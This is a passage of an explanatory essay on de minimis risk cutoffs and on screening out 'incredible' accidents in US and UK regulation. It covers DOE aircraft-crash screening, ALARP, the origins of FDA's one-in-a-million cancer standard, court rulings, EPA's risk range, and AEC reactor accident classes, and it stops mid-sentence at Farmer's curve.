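# De minimis risk thresholds and the screening out of "incredible" events in regulation

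## What does it mean to call a risk de minimis or an event incredible?

A de minimis threshold is a level of risk below which a regulator treats a hazard as too small to act on. Regulators of food additives, contaminated land, chemical plants and nuclear reactors all use some version of it, most often set at one in a million. Nuclear engineers similarly call some accidents "incredible", meaning so improbable that designers and regulators need not provide for them. Both practices involve screening, which means deciding in advance which hazards or events to leave out of detailed analysis. Companies that build advanced AI and the legislators who regulate them now face a similar choice.

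The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where one store holds waste contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. DOE expects its contractors to estimate how often an aircraft would accidentally crash into such a facility. If the estimate exceeds one crash in a million years, they must also work out what the crash would damage and release. According to the *Review of DOE Standard 3014* (2019), by staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, the contractor first estimated 2.46 crashes in a million years for the Los Alamos store. It then lowered the estimate to 0.908 by allowing for unoccupied space, retaining walls and vehicle barriers. Under DOE's *Methodology for Aircraft Crash Release Frequency Screening* (1996), an analyst whose total falls below the guideline value stops the analysis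 and documents the result. For the waste tanks at Hanford, in Washington State, *Assessment of Aircraft Crash Frequency for the Hanford site* gives 7.1 crashes in a million years, so DOE's standard required a study of the consequences.

The calculation itself is simple. For each type of aircraft and each phase of flight, the analyst multiplies four numbers, then adds up the products:

F = Σ (N × P × f × A)

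N is the number of flights, takeoffs or landings in a year, and P is the chance that any one of them ends in a crash. The factor f is the chance, per square mile, that a crash happens at the facility's location. A is the facility's effective area, its footprint enlarged to allow for wingspan, angle of descent and skidding. *Frequency Estimates for Aircraft Crashes into Nuclear Facilities* (Heindel, 1997) applies the formula to Los Alamos, where private aircraft make about 4,400 landings a year on a path near one large laboratory building. Multiplying by a crash rate of 2 in 100,000 landings, a location factor of 0.0015 per square mile and an area of 0.034 square miles gives a crash frequency of 4.5 in a million a year. This exceeds the cutoff even without counting other air traffic.

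The calculated frequency is proportional to the target area, so reducing the area lowers the frequency by the same proportion. The waste store's contractor cut its target area by about 39 percent to exclude space that held no hazardous material, although DOE offered that reduction for cases where the vulnerable part is a "small fraction" of the whole. The contractor also averaged the effect of the walls over all sides of the building when it could have used the worst side. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board staff blamed DOE's loose guidance as much as the contractor.

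The choice of method can matter more than any of these adjustments. Before 1997 the laboratory used its own method, which put the crash frequency at every one of its nuclear facilities below one in a million a year, so nobody evaluated the consequences of a crash. Heindel applied DOE's new method to the same 1993 airport log and found nine of thirteen facilities at or above that threshold, the highest at 120 in a million a year.

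Analysts at DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina changed the crash rate instead. They argued that DOE's figure implied three or four crashes on the site's 310 square miles over 65 years, but none had occurred, so they could divide the rate by four. The lower rate removed aircraft crashes from the analysis for every defense nuclear facility on the site. The Board's staff called the reasoning flawed because it used past history to predict the future. That objection seems too strong, because if four crashes were expected, the chance of seeing none would be only about 2 percent. But the analysts also left out Army and Forest Service flights over the site, and the absence of crashes is poor support for ignoring those flights.

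### Three kinds of cutoff

The term *de minimis* comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." The risk analyst C. Whipple applied the idea to regulation in a 1984 conference paper. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, which is partly based on that paper, describes a de minimis risk as one that escapes regulatory attention because it is small. A regulator can use the idea to set a standard, to decide that a hazard needs no standard, or to let a breach pass, as a police officer does with a driver one mile per hour over the limit. Most risks that a de minimis rule would exempt already go unregulated for practical reasons, but Whipple worried that a formal rule might look like official approval of them.

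Three different things go under these names, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

Some cutoffs limit individual risk, the added chance that a given person comes to harm. The best-known is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime, a figure that began in US food regulation. Societal risk describes how many people could come to harm and how likely each number is. A risk that is small for each person can still harm many people. If 100 million people each carry a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, about 100 of them will get cancer from this added risk.

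Other cutoffs apply to how often an event occurs, regardless of whom it hurts. DOE's aircraft figure, for example, is for the frequency of crashes, whether a crash kills nobody or spreads plutonium over a town.

"Incredible" began as a verbal judgment that an engineer could make without calculation. Analysts have since tied the word to numbers. By 1997, according to Heindel, "credible" generally meant a chance of more than one in a million a year. The number makes the judgment easier to check, though the Los Alamos results suggest how much an accident's credibility can depend on the formula in use that year.

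### Leaving a hazard out and accepting a risk

DOE chose one in a million as its cutoff for aircraft crashes to decide where to spend effort, not because it had found rarer crashes acceptable. DOE's *Frequency Screening Guidelines* (1996) explains that no screening value is universally accepted, and that zero risk is impossible without closing a programme, which can shift its risks onto others. The department therefore treats scenarios below the cutoff as "safe enough" only for the purpose of deciding that they merit no further resources. DOE's *Structural Response Screening Guidelines* (1996) adds that this "by no means implies" that such accidents are acceptable risks. It also applies the cutoff to the sum over all types of aircraft, so that a contractor cannot pass each type separately. The 1996 standard was reaffirmed in 2006, and that version was still the latest listed in the Defense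 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *DOE Standards of Interest to the DNFSB* (2026).

This is a reasonable argument about how to use analysts' time, but whether an accident deserves more study depends on how bad it would be as well as how often it would happen. Once a facility holds enough material to matter, DOE applies the same frequency test to a modest release and a very large one.

A risk acceptance criterion limits the total risk a plant or activity may pose, whereas a screening cutoff determines what analysts may leave out when they estimate that risk. In nuclear power, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates their frequencies and consequences. It starts from a mishap such as a broken pipe, an earthquake or a loss of electric power, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. One of its main outputs is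 core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel. If a regulator allows a total of one in 10,000 a year and lets analysts omit any hazard that contributes less than one in a million, each omitted hazard accounts for less than 1 percent of the allowance. That is a good reason not to spend months modelling the hazard, but it does not show that the plant meets the criterion.

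Screening also affects what people build. The design basis is the set of events and hazard levels that a plant must be able to withstand, and DOE stated its aircraft cutoff in terms of the design basis. DOE's current order, *Facility Safety* (2026), requires contractors to use safety analysis to identify the functions that prevent or limit design-basis accidents, including those with human causes, and then the controls that perform those functions. If a crash has been screened out of the analysis, designers have no reason to thicken a wall to withstand it.

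### Tolerable risk and ALARP

British regulators use two lines to divide risks into three bands. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations. HSE did so in 1988 and extended the scheme to other industries in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The upper line is a one in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The lower line is one in a million per year for both groups.

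HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, sets out the requirements for each band. A risk above the upper line is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it "almost irrespective of cost". A risk between the lines is tolerable only if the operator shows, case by case, that it is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, and the operator may make its case by citing up-to-date and relevant codes, standards and good practice. The lowest band is therefore not quite a de minimis exemption, because the duty to reduce risk still applies, even though the operator's case is easier to make.

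That duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and from older case law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer must avert a risk unless the money, time and trouble required are grossly disproportionate to the gain. For example, a guard rail that lowers one worker's yearly chance of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 for 30 years prevents 0.003 of a death on average, which is worth £6,000 if the government values a prevented death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to £6,000 on the rail, but ALARP requires the employer to install it even if it costs more, unless the excess is grossly disproportionate, and the law sets no figure for that limit.

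In nuclear power this arrangement is now in dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), commissioned by the Prime Minister, blamed an "erosion of the ALARP principle" for steadily rising costs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with proportionality to the level of risk. The proposal had some judicial support, as the court in *Quantum v Baker* had called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The UK government's milder response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have an expert panel define the three bands for nuclear use by June 2026, but left the framework itself alone. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some of the clarifications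 of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Outside the nuclear sector, HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles.

### Putting the cutoffs on one scale

"One in a million" means little without a period of time. Spread evenly over a 70-year life, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk is about 1.4 in 100 million a year. A limit of one in a million *a year* is 70 times looser, and a person who lives at that limit for 70 years has a total risk of about 1 in 14,000. At the Los Alamos waste store's crash risk of 0.908 in a million a year, a facility that operates for 50 years has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a crash. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board staff thought a criterion based on the facility's lifetime would be more suitable.

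DOE itself confused yearly risk with lifetime risk. It cited the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as precedents for leaving out accidents rarer than one in a million a year. But EPA's figure, from its 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, is a person's added chance of cancer over a lifetime. The precedent fails because EPA's figure covers a different period and counts cancers rather than crashes. The difference in period makes DOE's cutoff looser than EPA's, while counting crashes makes it stricter, because not every crash would kill someone. If one crash in 70 killed the nearest resident, that person's risk of death over a 70-year lifetime at DOE's cutoff would equal EPA's figure. If every crash did, the risk would be 70 times higher.

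The table lists the main figures in millionths per year, including two from outside the cases above. Analysts of older US reactors have typically left out external hazards, such as floods or high winds, that each add less than one in a million a year to core damage frequency. Aircraft certifiers treat a catastrophic failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour; the annual figure in the table is based on 3,000 flight hours a year.

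| Figure | Role | Millionths per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA lifetime cancer risk, one in a million | Cutoff | 0.014 | Cancer in one exposed person |
| HSE lower line | Edge of "broadly acceptable" | 1 | Death of one person |
| HSE upper line, public | Limit | 100 | Death of one person |
| HSE upper line, workers | Limit | 1,000 | Death of one person |
| DOE aircraft crash | Cutoff | 1 | Crashes into one facility |
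| External hazard at an older US reactor | Cutoff | 1 | Core damage at one plant from one hazard |
| "Extremely improbable" aircraft failure | Design target | about 3 | One type of failure on one aircraft |

Only the first four rows concern people, and of these, EPA counts cancers while HSE counts deaths. The other rows concern facilities, plants and aircraft, so comparing them with the first four requires further estimates of how often the event kills people and how many it kills. The three entries of exactly 1 therefore describe three different levels of safety.

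Radiation protection also has to convert dose to risk. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation links its decisions to HSE's scheme (ONR 2017), and its guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year for the dose a nuclear site gives to a member of the public. The usual model assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero, at roughly a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. On that model, 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million, which is HSE's lower line. The UK government calls the target overly conservative, since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. The World Nuclear Association similarly sees a "double standard" in regulating planned human-made exposures, however small, while leaving doses from food and airline flights uncontrolled, according to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear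 industry* (2026). On the same model, though, 2.6 mSv carries a yearly risk of about 130 in a million, which is above HSE's upper line for the public, so a limit based on everyday exposure could allow a nuclear site to impose a risk that HSE calls intolerable.

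## Where does the one-in-a-million standard come from, and how is it applied?

The one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk entered US law as a way for regulators to work with a total ban on additives that cause cancer. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids regulators to call a food additive safe if it "is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Cooper, who was chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the late 1970s, writes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that similar clauses cover colour additives and drugs given to food animals. The ban applies at any dose. Arthur Flemming, then health secretary, told Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that causes cancer.

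The ban soon became a problem for cattle farmers, who gave their animals diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen and a carcinogen, to make them grow faster. Because treated animals clear the drug quickly, Congress in 1962 allowed carcinogens in feed if they did not harm the animal and if a test approved by FDA would find "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. Under this "DES proviso", food could still contain the drug in amounts too small for the test to detect. Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that newer tests kept revealing residues that older ones had missed, and recalled that it had cost $10 million to take hormone-treated chickens off the market. Her amendment to remove the proviso failed, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995).

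The legal standard now depended on how little of a substance laboratory equipment could detect. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019), a memoir by a former FDA scientist, describes the same difficulty with aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen that a mould produces on peanuts and other crops. FDA set its limit at the lowest level chemists could reliably detect, at first 30 micrograms per kilogram and then 20. By 1972 they could detect 2, and a limit that low would have condemned a large part of the peanut crop. The approach could also permit more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one if the potent one was harder to detect.

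### The virtually safe dose

A statistics paper already offered a solution. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (10-6 means one in a million), traces that paper to a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, Flemming advised Americans not to buy cranberries because some contained traces of a carcinogenic herbicide. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide which carcinogens were safe and at what levels, and the institute's director assigned the statistical work to Nathan Mantel.

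Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that an experiment can only put an upper limit on a risk, so a regulator who insists on absolute safety may accept a large hazard. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 4.5 percent, at 99 percent confidence. Showing directly that a risk is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million mice, all free of tumours. Mantel and Bryan therefore proposed choosing a tiny risk, calling it "virtual safety", and calculating the corresponding dose from smaller experiments. They used one in 100 million as an example and said openly that it was arbitrary; Mantel later told Kelly that they "just pulled it out of a hat."

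FDA adopted an earlier figure in a 1973 proposed rule on animal drugs, then changed it to one in a million in the final rule of 1977. Rodricks credits the choice to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's general counsel, who settled on it after long discussions with scientists. Hutt also dropped the word "virtually" because, he used to say, FDA did not permit doses that were only virtually safe. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* attributes the change to public comment and cites a later notice, from 1979. But Kelly found that the proposal had drawn only two comments, even though the commissioner had asked for views on the threshold.

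### What Kelly found

By 1991 regulators were using a one-in-a-million risk standard to guide the cleanup of hazardous waste sites, and Kelly, a toxicology consultant, tried to find out why. She searched toxicological, medical and regulatory databases and telephoned officials at the White House, EPA, FDA and the Department of Agriculture, two former EPA administrators, environmental groups, law firms and congressional staff. Someone at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." No official at an agency that used the number knew its basis or could point to a document explaining it. One thought it matched the chance of being struck by lightning, and another assumed that people had liked the sound of the phrase.

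Kelly's survey was informal, and she gives no count of the people she reached. Most of her databases also began in the mid-1970s, after FDA's first proposal. Still, she traced the number to the 1973 notice and to Mantel and Bryan, so its origin is documented. Neither Kelly nor Rodricks, who took part in the discussions, gives a reason for choosing one in a million over, say, one in 100,000. Rodricks calls the figure a policy choice.

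Kelly's more serious complaint is that other agencies later turned FDA's screening cutoff into a risk acceptance criterion, the most risk they would accept. FDA had defined the number as a risk that was "essentially zero", below which the agency would not look further, and had stated that it did not define an acceptable residue. Kelly compares the change to making one mile per hour, a speed at which a car is practically standing still, the speed limit on a motorway. Her paper argues against expensive cleanups, but the history supports her on this point.

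### From a mouse to a dose

To find the dose that corresponds to one in a million, a toxicologist gives groups of animals large doses for most of their lives and counts tumours. The toxicologist then takes an upper limit on the extra risk at some tested dose and draws a straight line from that point down to zero risk at zero dose:

dose at target risk = tested dose × (target risk ÷ risk at tested dose)

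A hypothetical chemical causes tumours in at most 10 percent of rats at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One in a million is 100,000 times smaller than 10 percent, so the dose must also be 100,000 times smaller, or 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram. A person who weighs 70 kilograms could then take in 7 micrograms a day. If all of it came from 300 grams of meat, the meat could contain about 23 micrograms per kilogram. At a target of one in 10,000, these limits would be 100 times higher.

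Mantel and Bryan assumed that risk follows the tail of a bell curve rather than a straight line, moving out by one standard deviation for every tenfold cut in dose. A risk of 4.5 percent lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The difference is 3.917, so the dose must fall by a factor of 10 to the power 3.917, or about 8,300. Risk eventually falls much faster than dose on this curve, so reaching a very small risk takes a smaller cut in dose than it would on a straight line. Rodricks writes that FDA abandoned the method because several publications had shown that it could underestimate the risk at low doses.

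The FDA changed the formula as well as the target, and the two changes had opposite effects. The table applies both versions to Mantel and Bryan's examples.

| Mice with tumours | Upper limit on risk at tested dose | Safe dose, Mantel and Bryan at 1 in 100 million | Safe dose, straight line at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 37% | 1/190,000 of tested dose | 1/370,000 |
| 0 of 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 | 1/45,000 |
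| 10 of 100 | 19.2% | 1/55,000 | 1/192,000 |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.45% | 1/1,000 | 1/4,500 |

FDA had nominally made its standard a hundred times looser, but the permitted dose in these examples fell by a factor of two to five. A target risk therefore means little without the formula used with it, much as the calculated crash frequency at Los Alamos depended on the choice of method.

Toxicologists usually regard a straight-line extrapolation from high doses as cautious, because many chemicals probably do proportionately less harm at low doses, but it can also underestimate the risk. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice a single dose of a carcinogen and then treated some of them with a second substance that promotes tumours. In the mice given both, a 30-fold smaller dose of the carcinogen reduced the effect only threefold,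 so a straight line drawn from the higher doses would have underestimated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more. They thought the line might still be reasonable for continuous exposure to non-toxic doses, which is closer to how people take in food contaminants.

European food regulators use a ratio of doses instead of stating a risk. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* explains that they estimate a lower limit on the dose that causes a 10 percent response and divide it by the amount people consume. If the result is above 10,000, they treat the chemical as a low priority. If risk is proportional to dose, though, a ten-thousandth of that dose carries a risk of one in 100,000, so the European test is about ten times looser than FDA's one-in-a-million standard.

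### What "no residue" means now

FDA's rule for animal drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), was still in force in August 2026. Under the rule, FDA first calculates the concentration in the whole diet that would give the test animals a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It then converts this into a concentration for each edible tissue, allowing for how much of the diet comes from animals. The drugmaker must supply a test sensitive enough to detect the residue at that concentration. FDA approves the drug only if the test detects no residue, if necessary after the animals have gone through a waiting period before slaughter.

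For some years FDA had gone further and counted any residue below the one-in-a-million level as "no residue", even if the test detected it. In 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel ruled that FDA could reject a test for being too insensitive, and need not demand the most sensitive one available, but could not count a detected residue as "no residue". FDA proposed a new definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), and the regulation now requires that the approved test detect no residue. FDA uses the one-in-a-million level to decide how sensitive the test must be, but the statute still forbids any residue that the test detects.

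FDA scientists also applied the one-in-a-million standard to untested chemicals. Whipple (1987) describes their method in *De Minimis Risk*, the proceedings of a 1985 workshop. The scientists collected the potencies of carcinogens from many long-term animal studies and calculated the exposure that would keep most of them below a chosen lifetime risk. An untested chemical below that exposure is very unlikely to exceed that risk, even if it turns out to cause cancer. In 1995 FDA applied this approach to substances that migrate from packaging into food, exempting them from full review below 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, or about 1.5 micrograms a day. Known carcinogens were not exempt because the Delaney Clause still applied to them.

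Toxicologists have since extended the idea into the "threshold of toxicological concern", a set of daily doses below which a chemical of known structure needs no testing of its own. They do not apply it to a few unusually potent families, such as chemicals resembling aflatoxin. Drug regulators also use 1.5 micrograms a day for impurities that may damage DNA, but they associate it with a lifetime risk of one in 100,000.

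### When may an agency ignore a small risk?

US courts have treated very small risks differently under different statutes. The Supreme Court addressed the issue in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene decision). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million in capital spending and reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

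The Court struck the rule down. Justice Stevens's lead opinion, parts of which lacked a majority, held that OSHA must first find a "significant" risk at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to decide where in the million-fold range between these examples a risk becomes significant, and wrote that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

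The gap between Stevens's two examples is narrower than it looks, because the first is the risk from a single drink of water and the second is the risk from a habit. Someone who drank five glasses of such water a day for 70 years would have a total risk of about 1 in 8,000, more than a hundred times FDA's cutoff. The industry's own witnesses testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about 1 in 2,000 for each worker, half the risk in Stevens's example of a significant one.

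OSHA came to treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as its benchmark. The National Academies found that OSHA had not regulated workplace carcinogens below that level, largely because of technical feasibility. They also found that some OSHA limits left much larger risks, including an estimated 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics.

The Benzene decision allowed an agency to ignore small risks because the statute required safe workplaces, which need not be free of risk. The Delaney Clause did not allow this, but in 1986 FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. FDA argued that it had inherent authority to disregard any lifetime risk below one in a million, and the consumer group Public Citizen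 sued. Hutt, who had proposed the one-in-a-million figure while at FDA, defended the dyes for the cosmetics industry.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that a person would run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger. The court also recognized that a strict ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk from some other kind of toxicity.

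The judges nevertheless ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance". Courts normally presume that an agency may overlook trifles unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges thought it had been here. Congress had told FDA to weigh exposure and other factors for every other hazard in colour additives, but for cancer it left nothing to weigh once the agency found that a dye caused tumours. The usual argument that ignoring trifles saves an agency time did not help FDA either, because it had to do a full risk assessment before it could call the risk trivial. The same applies to many de minimis rules, since a cutoff saves little work if the regulator must estimate a risk precisely to know that it falls below the cutoff.

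In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court applied the same reasoning to EPA, which had allowed traces of carcinogenic pesticides in processed food because the risk was negligible. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the court's conclusion that Congress had meant to ban carcinogenic additives "regardless of amount or significance of risk". The ruling meant EPA would have to withdraw pesticides it considered safe. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required instead "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", counting exposure from food, water and household use together. EPA has generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as meeting that standard.

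The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives. Shaheen describes how FDA barred the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but still allowed it in food and oral medicines, and how the Center for Science in the Public Interest petitioned for a complete ban in 2022. FDA granted the petition in January 2025. It acknowledged that the dye causes tumours in male rats by a process that does not occur in humans, but the clause required the ban anyway.

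### EPA's range

Air pollution law took a third approach. The Clean Air Act required EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", and EPA had weighed cost and technical feasibility in setting limits on factories' vinyl chloride emissions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could not consider those factors when deciding what was safe. The court added that safe did not mean free of risk, and that EPA should determine which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live".

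In response, EPA decided that it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would then try to bring as many people as possible below one in a million. Benzene was the first carcinogen it regulated this way. Travis (1988) reports that EPA had proposed four possible levels of acceptable benzene risk and maintained that its choice would be of little use under other statutes. Travis disagreed and argued that a level based on the size of the exposed population could be used in other decisions too.

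The same two numbers appear in EPA's 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites. Officials start at one in a million, the "point of departure", and may move towards one in 10,000 if conditions at the site justify it, and in some circumstances beyond. Kelly quotes an EPA lawyer who helped draft the rules, who explained that a single strict level would have ruled out many cleanup methods before anyone could compare them. A risk of one in 10,000 over a 70-year life is about 1.4 in a million a year. The less strict end of EPA's range is therefore close to HSE's lower line, although HSE counts deaths rather than cancers.

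The National Academies concluded that EPA almost never regulates a risk below one in a million and almost always regulates one above one in 10,000. Between those levels, the decision depends heavily on how many people are exposed. Two studies in Whipple's volume found that agencies usually acted on a lifetime risk above one in a million if it fell on the whole US population, but that for small groups even one in 10,000 was borderline. EPA had earlier left some people near zinc-oxide plants and lead smelters with estimated risks of 3 in 1,000.

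EPA still works with this range. In its reviews of industrial chemicals, it uses one in 10,000 as the benchmark for workers, ten times stricter than OSHA's figure. In 2024 it applied its two-step air pollution test to plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, and aimed to reduce the risk to the most exposed neighbours to about one in 10,000. In July 2025 President Trump gave about 40 of those plants two more years to comply but did not change the benchmark.

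### "Below regulatory concern"

In the 1980s, better chemistry strengthened the case for a general cutoff. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* explains that laboratories could now detect some substances at parts per trillion, and that carcinogens were turning out to be fairly common and to vary widely in potency. EPA's radiation office preferred "below regulatory concern" to "de minimis" because the first phrase meant only that an agency had more urgent things to do, while the second implied that society should not care. At the 1985 workshop, Richard Ayres objected that a de minimis policy would give "undeserved moral legitimacy" to the creation of small risks. Whipple thought public acceptance might decide whether such a policy could work at all.

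In July 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it would consider exempting slightly radioactive materials from its controls, which could allow them to go to ordinary landfills or into recycled metal or consumer products. The policy allowed a dose of up to 10 millirem (0.1 millisieverts) a year to any individual, or 1 millirem a year where a practice would expose many people. It also limited the total dose to the population. The NRC noted that these doses were small compared with natural background radiation.

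The public reaction was hostile. Environmental groups and many local officials saw the policy as a plan to put nuclear waste in town dumps without labels or monitoring, and several states passed laws to keep such waste under control. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but leading critics refused to take part. Congress declared in the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that the policy would have no effect, and the NRC formally withdrew it the following year.

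Critics had a reasonable case. On the usual assumption of a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, 10 millirem a year carries a yearly risk of 5 in a million. Over 70 years, the risk is about 1 in 2,900, which is 350 times FDA's cutoff and more than three times the upper end of EPA's range. Even the stricter limit, for practices that would expose many people, allows a 70-year risk of about 1 in 29,000. The NRC was asking people to accept as negligible a risk that EPA would normally have regulated if it had come from a chemical plant. The NRC has since continued to approve the disposal of slightly radioactive material in ordinary landfills, one application at a time, usually where the expected dose is no more than a few millirem a year.

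## How did nuclear regulators come to treat some accidents as incredible?

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, judged a proposed reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts found believable. For a water-cooled reactor this was usually a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers had to show that the plant could survive this accident without endangering its neighbours, but they could ignore anything worse. According to Mounfield's *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants*, the phrase stayed in common use until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, though its meaning varied with the type of reactor.

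Regulators also used the same accident to help decide where a plant could be built. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of reactor safety, describes draft siting rules by the AEC's Clifford Beck. An analyst estimated how much radioactive material was in the core, how the weather would spread it and what dose people would receive, then used the results to set an exclusion area with no residents and a low-population zone. Beck assumed that the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, would hold.

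*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes several failed attempts by the AEC to also estimate how likely severe accidents were. In 1950 the agency's safety advisers said that proof that the chance of disaster was only one in a million would settle their worries about the Hanford reactors, but the contractor had too little operating experience to supply it. A 1957 study for Congress, WASH-740, estimated that an accident in which cooling and containment both failed could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

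A 1965 update for larger reactors raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor estimated that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 20 trillion, and the AEC published none of them.

### When containment might not hold

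Larger reactors also undermined Beck's assumption. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and manufacturers had not enlarged containment buildings in proportion to the reactors inside them. In 1966 the AEC's advisers were reviewing plants at Dresden, Illinois, and Indian Point, New York, when they recognized that a molten core might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. Engineers named the problem the "China syndrome", after their joke that the core would melt all the way to China.

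Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that experts had "counted on containment to keep any radioactivity from escaping in every case". They now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too unlikely to make reactors unsafe.

Some advisers wanted stronger containment. General Electric (GE), which built reactors, proposed making the emergency cooling so redundant that the core would not melt. The AEC refused to relax containment requirements in exchange, but its task force endorsed GE's approach to cooling. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The claim that a meltdown was incredible now depended much more on pumps and valves working when needed.

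In December 1971 the AEC applied this judgment to environmental impact statements. It proposed nine classes of accident, from trivial to very serious, and told applicants to evaluate all but the first and last. Class 9 covered successive failures more severe than those in the design basis, and people came to use the term loosely for a core meltdown. The AEC conceded that the consequences could be severe but said the probability was so small that applicants need not discuss them. Wellock gives the AEC's figure for this probability as one in 100 million. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1980) records critics' complaints that the AEC had supplied no analysis to support its conclusion.

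The AEC never finalized the proposal, but it and the NRC, which took over regulation in 1975, followed it for more than eight years. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the practice in *Hodder v. NRC* (1978) because such accidents were extremely improbable. The NRC's staff made an exception for floating power plants. They thought a meltdown was no more likely at sea than on land, but a molten core could fall into the water and spread contamination. Their reasoning was sound, and it also applied to land-based reactors near large cities, where a meltdown could do far more harm than elsewhere.

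### Farmer's curve

In Britain F. R. Farmer, a nuclear safety expert, thought it arbitrary to regulate reactors by a short list of design-basis accidents. In 1967 he proposed considering a whole range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and the frequency of the accident on the other, and added a limit line that no accident should exceed. A line of this kind has the form:

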